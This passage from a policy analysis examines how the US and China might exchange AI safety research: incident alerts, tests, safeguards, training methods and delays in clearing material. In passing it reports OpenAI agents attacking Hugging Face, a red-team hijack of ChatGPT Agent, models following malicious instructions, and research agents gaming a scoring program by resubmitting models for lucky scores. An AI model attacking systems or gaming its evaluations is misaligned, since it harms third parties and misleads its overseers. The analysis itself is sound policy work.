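B also needs a reason to believe the warning, since a government that attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident. A could include the internet addresses its agents are using. B could then check its own logs for them and block them within hours, even if it doubted A's motives.

An alert cannot help until somebody knows what has happened. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week after the attack ended.

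**Evaluation methods.** General testing software is the easiest material on the list to publish, and governments have already published some. The British institute offers a tool called Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation offers one called Moonshot. Individual test questions are harder to publish, because a developer may train its system on them, perhaps by accident, and the score then means little. States could exchange unpublished tests in tranches, since each test is useful on its own and the receiver can check whether it detects a planted fault.

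States shouldn't share tests that involve weapons knowledge with a rival, even a piece at a time. Instead, each state could test its own systems, or an intermediary could run the tests and report only whether the system passed.

Evaluation results suit a reciprocal exchange that is repeated in stages. They show a rival where a state's systems are weak, but the two states can easily make the trade even by running the same test on one named system each, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They could repeat the swap with each major release, and either could stop if the other did.

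However, China has less power than the United States to withhold results. Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American officials can test them without asking. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret and don't sell access in mainland China. China would therefore gain more access from an exchange of results, while the United States would mainly gain China's own findings and information about unreleased models.

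**Safeguards** include filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what an agent does. A state can describe the idea behind a safeguard without revealing much, as with the early nuclear locks. The exact settings of a filter should stay secret because they would help an attacker get past it. Fitting a complex safeguard to another state's system would probably take joint work, which Ding thinks rivals allow only after long technical contact.

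**Training methods.** In one widely used safety technique, people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers like the ones those people preferred. This makes models safer but also much more useful. A rival that receives such a method may end up with a stronger system, and neither side can predict how much stronger.

A stronger system can also be more dangerous to everybody. Suppose sharing a method raises the receiver's payoff by 3 and lowers the giver's payoff by 1, but also makes both states worse off by 1 because more powerful systems are now in use. If A and B swap methods, each ends up with 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so they have no reason to trade even if k is zero. The methods are also expensive to test, since the receiver has to train a model to see whether they work, and a method with a missing step may be worthless.

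**Verification tools.** A tool that only one state trusts can't reassure the other, so there is little point in keeping it secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Payment might attract independent researchers, but an intelligence agency that found a way to fake compliance would have stronger reasons not to report it. Each state therefore needs to have its own experts examine every part of a tool, as the United States and Russia did with equipment for monitoring warheads.

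The following matches are this reference's own analysis.

| Material | Can a state withhold it? | Can both sides value it? | Can the receiver test it? | Does it divide? | Best route and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Not without risk to itself | Only afterwards | Partly, against its own logs | Yes, into a warning and an explanation | Send warnings unconditionally, since delay hurts both; match or pool the full reports later |
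| Evaluation methods | Yes, until someone publishes them | Roughly, by trying them | Yes, with a planted fault | Yes, test by test | Publish general tools; release unpublished tests in tranches; use an intermediary for weapons-related tests |
| Evaluation results | Yes, except for models anyone can download | Roughly, if both use the same test | Only with access to the model | Yes, system by system | Matched disclosure, repeated as tit-for-tat, because each new system gives both sides something to swap |
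| Safeguards | The details, but hardly the idea | Poorly | Partly, by attacking them | Yes, into the idea and the details | Publish the idea; keep the settings secret, because they help attackers |
| Training methods | Yes | Poorly | Slowly and at high cost | Badly | No exchange between rivals, because the gain in ability may outweigh the gain in safety |
| Verification tools | Yes, but to little purpose | They hardly need to | Yes, with its own experts | Yes, part by part | Develop in the open and publish, because both sides have to trust the same tool |

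Much of this material can be shared without a special arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. An official exchange is worthwhile mainly for material that scientists can't or won't publish.

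### What companies and allied institutes have tried

OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing American developers, tried something close to a matched exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings that August. Each company gave the other access over the internet, without sharing the model files, and switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

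The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were more vulnerable than OpenAI's reasoning models to some attempts to bypass their safeguards. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more false statements. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated crimes, including terrorist attacks.

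Each company gave up little in the exchange, because customers could already use the models and each company kept control of its own model. The exchange exposed the tests more than the models, since a company that runs a model can usually see the questions people send to it. Two rival states would need either a promise not to record the test questions or a sealed environment that made recording impossible.

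The exchange also survived a dispute between the two companies. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, but said that access for safety testing would continue. Two governments could agree in advance to make a similar exemption for safety testing if they cut off other access.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a broader arrangement. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them and abilities that cause concern. The agreement is closer to diffuse reciprocity than to tit-for-tat, because the published terms don't require an equal return for each item.

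Outsiders can't easily judge how much the members have shared, because most of it would be confidential. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to exchange information about Chinese companies that were copying their models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers. If so, the agreement is useful to its members partly because it helps keep a rival out, and Chinese companies are unlikely to want to share their own safety reports there.

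Allied governments have gone further with joint testing. The British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024 and later that year tested two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In their tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity problems, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The companies gave the institutes early access, so neither government had to disclose a system of its own.

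A wider network of institutes, which does not include China, ran a pilot test in November 2024 on a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the pilot, and later rounds covered more languages and then AI agents. The teams found that small differences in how they set up the same test could change the results. In a matched exchange, B could therefore report a good score honestly and still mislead A, so rivals should agree on the settings before they swap any scores.

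Joint work can lead directly to repairs. In 2025 the American institute found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the underlying flaws within one working day of the institute's report. However, an exchange between a government and a company that wants its help is much easier to arrange than one between rivals.

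In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Altman's pledge resembles a response to an opening move in GRIT, since Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for a promise in return. It isn't clear whether either company has let such evaluators in yet.

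Later that month, six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made a separate set of promises with firmer dates in a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. Their representatives met officials on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

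An auditor inside OpenAI helps China only if China can see the findings and has some reason to believe them. If the auditors publish short reports in a standard form, China could ask its own companies to do the same, and the two governments would have comparable reports to exchange.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Each side gave its view of the risks and described the measures it had taken, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the official talks did not resume for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety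 Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called that gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been.

The two governments agreed to resume talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They next met in the United States in September, alongside trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described plans for an "incident line". He also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

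Trump and President Xi Jinping confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that month. Their governments described it in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would happen by November, while the Chinese government called it AI and said the exchange would happen in November.

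Neither statement defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Rivals have been more specific before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could start a war.

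An incident channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An AI channel might work better if it were staffed by technical experts whom each government had authorised, before any crisis, to report incidents without a minister's approval.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", though he was describing relations as a whole. Best practices would be a sensible place to start, because a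 government can explain how it tests a system without revealing the results or the most sensitive test questions.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters would need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

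The two governments gave different accounts of what the presidents said about AI at that meeting. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

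This could be a difference in emphasis, or the two sides may have understood the conversation differently. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is also a promise of restraint, not an agreement to share research. In their reported remarks, neither Bessent nor Xi said whether officials had exchanged testing practices, which Bessent had expected them to do.

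Safety talks can coexist with competition over chips, at least for a while. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, and argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in this lead gave him more room to approve the talks. That fits Lieshout's view that states worry less about relative gains when their capabilities differ. Chan's account also suggests that American support could weaken if China caught up.

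The dialogue's link to trade talks may prove to be a weakness. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the September session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. This gives the talks regular meetings and senior officials, and it lets negotiators trade a concession on safety for one on something else. But a dispute over chips or rare earths could hold up the safety talks, much as the trial of an American spy-plane pilot delayed academic visits in 1960. At the least, the incident channel should work whatever happens in the trade talks, because both sides would need it most when relations were bad.

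The trade talks also produced a published reciprocal commitment. Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) reports that the two countries have agreed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and that tariffs on around 90 per cent of the products involved will fall to the normal rate for trading partners. Equal dollar amounts needn't bring equal benefits, but each side can check whether the other has made the tariff cuts it promised.

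The governments have not published comparable terms for AI, such as a list of what each will provide, a schedule, or a rule for what happens if one side provides less. They have announced that they will talk and warn each other of incidents, and Bessent has said that they expect to share testing practices. Exchanging unpublished tests or results requires such terms, though a warning channel does not.

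By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Washington was accusing Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths as promised. Even modest progress on AI in Miami, such as an agreed definition of an incident or a named office at each end of the channel, would make the September agreement easier to use.

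## Whether the exchanges can keep pace with AI research

The American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel 28 months after their first official talks on AI. During those months, developers replaced their leading systems several times. An exchange of safety research that moved as slowly could deliver tests for systems no longer in use. How much this matters depends on how fast safety material becomes outdated and how long governments need to agree on an exchange, clear the material and hand it over.

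### How fast AI is changing

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by what it calls the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete with a 50% chance of success. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR estimates the horizon by giving a system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. In January 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The British AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

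The current rate is hard to estimate because existing tests can no longer reliably measure the best systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

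METR also spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI had caused most of the acceleration (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such measures exaggerate progress. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work and that AI agents do worse on messy tasks. If Naam is right, safety material probably goes out of date more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

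Another measure is how quickly others catch up with the leading systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares the best open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap roughly indicates how far apart the two countries are. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it estimated in October 2025. The lag is longer in some fields, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities. Developers on both sides may also have stronger unreleased models.

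### How fast governments can clear research

The best-documented wait is for an American export licence, which companies need to send controlled goods, software or technical information abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. If a licence takes the full 90 days, then at METR's January rate the time horizon would roughly double during the wait.

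The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process each of the roughly 30,500 applications it handled in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In 2023 the average was 38 days. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, critics cited reports that the bureau was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 per cent reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. These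 accounts can be consistent with the official average, which excludes pending applications.

Licensing times are only a partial guide to how quickly safety research could be exchanged. American export rules generally exempt published information, while secret government research would need a security review as well as a license. There seems to be no public figure for how long such reviews take on average, and Bucknall and colleagues describe governments' own procedures for managing the risks of cooperating with a rival as opaque.

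Negotiation can take longer than clearance. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 took eight months from the first site visits to the second explosion, even though both governments wanted it to succeed. The United States and Russia reached an agreement on warhead safety almost three years after the laboratory directors' first visits.

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during some of these waits.

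| Step | Time taken | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American export licence, 2025 | 62 days | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| A slow licence, as exporters describe it | 180 days | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 8 months | 4 times | 6.6 times |

Even an outside review with a company's full cooperation can fall behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it assessed had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

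### How delay changes the value of a disclosure

The time horizon shows how fast systems improve, not how fast safety research loses its value. Nobody seems to have measured the latter, so the following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a new disclosure is worth 3 to the receiver and loses half its value every six months, while the giver loses 1 by sharing it, whatever its age. The threshold θ is the lowest continuation factor at which tit-for-tat can sustain the exchange.

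| Delay | Worth to the receiver | θ at k = 0 | θ at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 3 months | 2.1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 0.75 | None high enough | None high enough |

If clearance takes six months, the exchange is still worthwhile, but the states need more confidence that it will continue. If clearance takes about nine and a half months, the item is worth only as much to the recipient as the giver loses by sharing it, and the exchange fails at every k. The 300-day reviews that some exporters reported would be just long enough to make the exchange fail.

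Delay does much less harm if the giver's loss from sharing an item falls at the same rate as the item's value to the receiver. After six months the item is worth 1.5 to the receiver, and the giver loses 0.5 by sharing it. The ratio is still three to one, so θ doesn't change. Each state gains 1 from the swap instead of 2, but neither has any more reason to cheat.

### Releasing material late on purpose

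If the cost falls faster than the value, states may want to delay a release. Suppose the cost halves every three months while the value still halves every six. At k = 1, θ is then 0.62 for six-month-old research, compared with 0.71 for new research. Bitter rivals might therefore sustain an exchange of older research even if they couldn't sustain an exchange of the latest work.

A state has good reason to delay sharing a report on a fault it has not yet repaired. If handing the report over at once would do A 4 units of harm, A would lose by swapping it for an item worth 3. If A repairs the fault in two months and the harm drops to 0.2, an equal swap gives each state a net gain of 2.2, even though the reports have lost about a fifth of their value.

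A repair has to reach users before a government describes it to a rival. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. A government that described a repair too early could help its rival build an attack just as cheaply.

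If the worry is that sharing research will help a rival catch up, the lag between open and closed models suggests how long to wait. After four to seven months, the rival may already have systems about as capable as the ones the research concerns. The research would then do less to help it catch up, and would arrive about when the rival needed it. This is only an inference from averages, and sharing a method that works on many generations of models could still reduce a lead.

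A deliberate delay can look like withholding, so the states should agree on its length in advance. Each quarter, for example, both could release the agreed kinds of material that had reached six months old since the last release. Each could also publish a digital fingerprint of every item when its researchers finished it. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but it would later let the other side check that nobody had altered the file. It couldn't prove that the researchers had reported the work honestly, or that a state had published a fingerprint for every item it should have.

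### When there is little left to withhold

A threat to withhold the next item means little if researchers publish most useful safety work anyway, but companies still keep some of the most informative material secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

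This only partly answers the objection, because research that speeds up AI development is among the worst material to exchange with a rival. The secrets worth exchanging are a narrower group, such as unpublished tests, results on unreleased models and full accounts of accidents. If companies began publishing those too, governments would have little left to exchange, though both countries would be safer.

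### When one side expects a decisive lead

A state that expects to win a decisive lead also expects the exchange to end then, so it has less reason to share beforehand. OpenAI has said it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Washington believed that such a system would put China permanently behind, it might treat the months before that date as the end of the exchange, and Beijing, expecting this, might stop sharing first.

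More frequent rounds help if it is uncertain when A will gain a decisive lead. Suppose A would keep sharing indefinitely if it never gained one. At k = 1 and with one round a year, A stops sharing once it thinks the chance of gaining the lead within the next year is above 29 per cent. With quarterly rounds, A keeps sharing until that chance exceeds 74 per cent, because most of the risk falls after the next return is due. This assumes that the items become smaller but keep the same ratio of value to cost. More frequent rounds don't help if A is confident that the lead will arrive in a particular month.

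Some evidence suggests that rounds can be short. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and Anthropic published the summary when it released the model. A full time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. In both cases, however, METR already had methods and staff in place and was dealing with a company in its own country.

The evidence that a decisive lead is approaching is also mixed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed makes such a lead more plausible. But Epoch estimates that the average lag of open models has grown by only about a month, which gives little sign that the leaders are pulling away quickly. Governments will act on what they believe about unreleased systems, and neither organisation can measure those for every developer.

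### When AI can rediscover the research

Automated research could also make an exchange unnecessary. If A's own AI systems can produce an equivalent method within days, A has no reason to trade for B's. If p is the probability that A would have had the method anyway by the time B's item arrived, the item is worth 3(1 − p) to A. At p = 0.5 this is 1.5, the same as after a six-month delay. Above p = 2/3, A gains less from the item than it loses by giving one in return.

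The most direct evidence comes from an August 2026 study involving Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

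1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and the results posted by the other agents.
2. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and checked that its general abilities had not dropped significantly.

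For all ten problems, the best-scoring methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers on seven of the problems. The agents surpassed the best human idea for each problem after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

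The comparison with people was lopsided. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

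A more important limit is that the agents worked only on problems with existing tests. They would have had no measure of success for failures that were new or too rare to have a test. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training.

For an exchange, this suggests that methods for repairing familiar faults will quickly lose value, while tests and accident reports may become more valuable. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a state with capable agents would have good reason to want its rival's tests too. A report of a new kind of accident would give the agents a problem they could not have found in the literature. Sharing may also still help automated researchers, because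 agents working on flattery did worse when they could not read one another's results, though this compares only one run with sharing and one without.

### Knowledge that lasts, and emergencies

Some safety knowledge loses value much more slowly than in the example. If an item worth 3 loses half its value every three years, it is still worth 2.4 after a year's delay. Chen and colleagues' study provides some evidence of slow ageing, since 98 per cent of the agents' methods on flattery built on an idea that human researchers had published in 2023. But the study also found that tests need adjusting as models get better, and METR's trouble with long time horizons shows that a test can become too easy. The idea behind a method or test may stay useful after the particular questions no longer are.

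A shared emergency could also make old material valuable again. If a spreading accident tripled the value of the item that had fallen to 0.75, it would be worth 2.25 and the states could trade it again. The best evidence is from the nuclear cases, where fear of unguarded bomb material after 1991 helped bring American and Russian laboratories together. The AI evidence is weaker. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they had already agreed to resume talks in May. An emergency could also raise the cost of sharing or increase k, if each government blamed the other.

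### A fast exchange with clearance in advance

Governments can save the most time by approving kinds of material instead of individual items. American officials already have a faster route for urgent export licences. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), it covers exports urgently needed to protect national security or the safety of life and property. But exporters must still justify each case, and its main example is support for American and allied military operations. An exchange between rivals would need a new arrangement, which might work like this:

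1. The two governments agree on a few categories for two years, such as incident alerts, tests for named faults and results on released models. For each one, they write a form that lists what an item must contain and what it must leave out.
2. Export-control and security officials in each country approve the forms before the exchange starts.
3. Each government gives a small office the power to release any item that fits a form. Security officials have five working days to object, and must identify the forbidden content. Alerts go out within a day.
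4. Every four weeks, the offices swap one item each through an intermediary, which checks that both files are complete before releasing them.
5. The receiver has ten working days to try the item, for instance by running a test on a system with a planted fault. If it finds a problem, the sender has five working days to explain or replace the item.
6. If an item is missing or still doesn't work, the other side withholds its next item in that category until it receives a good one. Two missed rounds in a row suspend everything except alerts, and officials meet within two weeks.
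7. The governments review the categories every six months, and either can remove one after giving a round's notice.

The review, trial and reply together take four weeks, so each side can learn whether an item was any good in time to respond in the next round or the one after. In the ageing example, an item loses only about a tenth of its value over those four weeks.

The suspension rule should also bar governments from stopping the exchanges over trade disputes. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to test the current thaw. Governments could still break the rule, but they would have to do so openly.

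The third step is probably the weakest. An official has five days to decide whether a file contains something that could help a rival, and AI progress may have made a once-harmless kind of test useful for building stronger systems. The official would also face more blame for releasing a secret than for missing a deadline. Even when Anthropic invited METR in as a reviewer, it redacted most of the key evidence, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

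Official attitudes in Washington make quick approval even less likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report lists the end of "rubber-stamping" among the bureau's achievements. According to the report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, which subjects foreign organisations to stricter controls, but only 16 new ones were granted in the last three quarters of 2025. Z.ai, which made the model in Epoch's Firefox study, has been on that list since January 2025.

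The governments could make the decision easier by starting with a very narrow list, such as new tests for faults that published papers already describe. A reviewer could apply it with little judgement. But the closer the material is to published work, the more likely the rival's researchers, or their AI agents, could produce it without an exchange.
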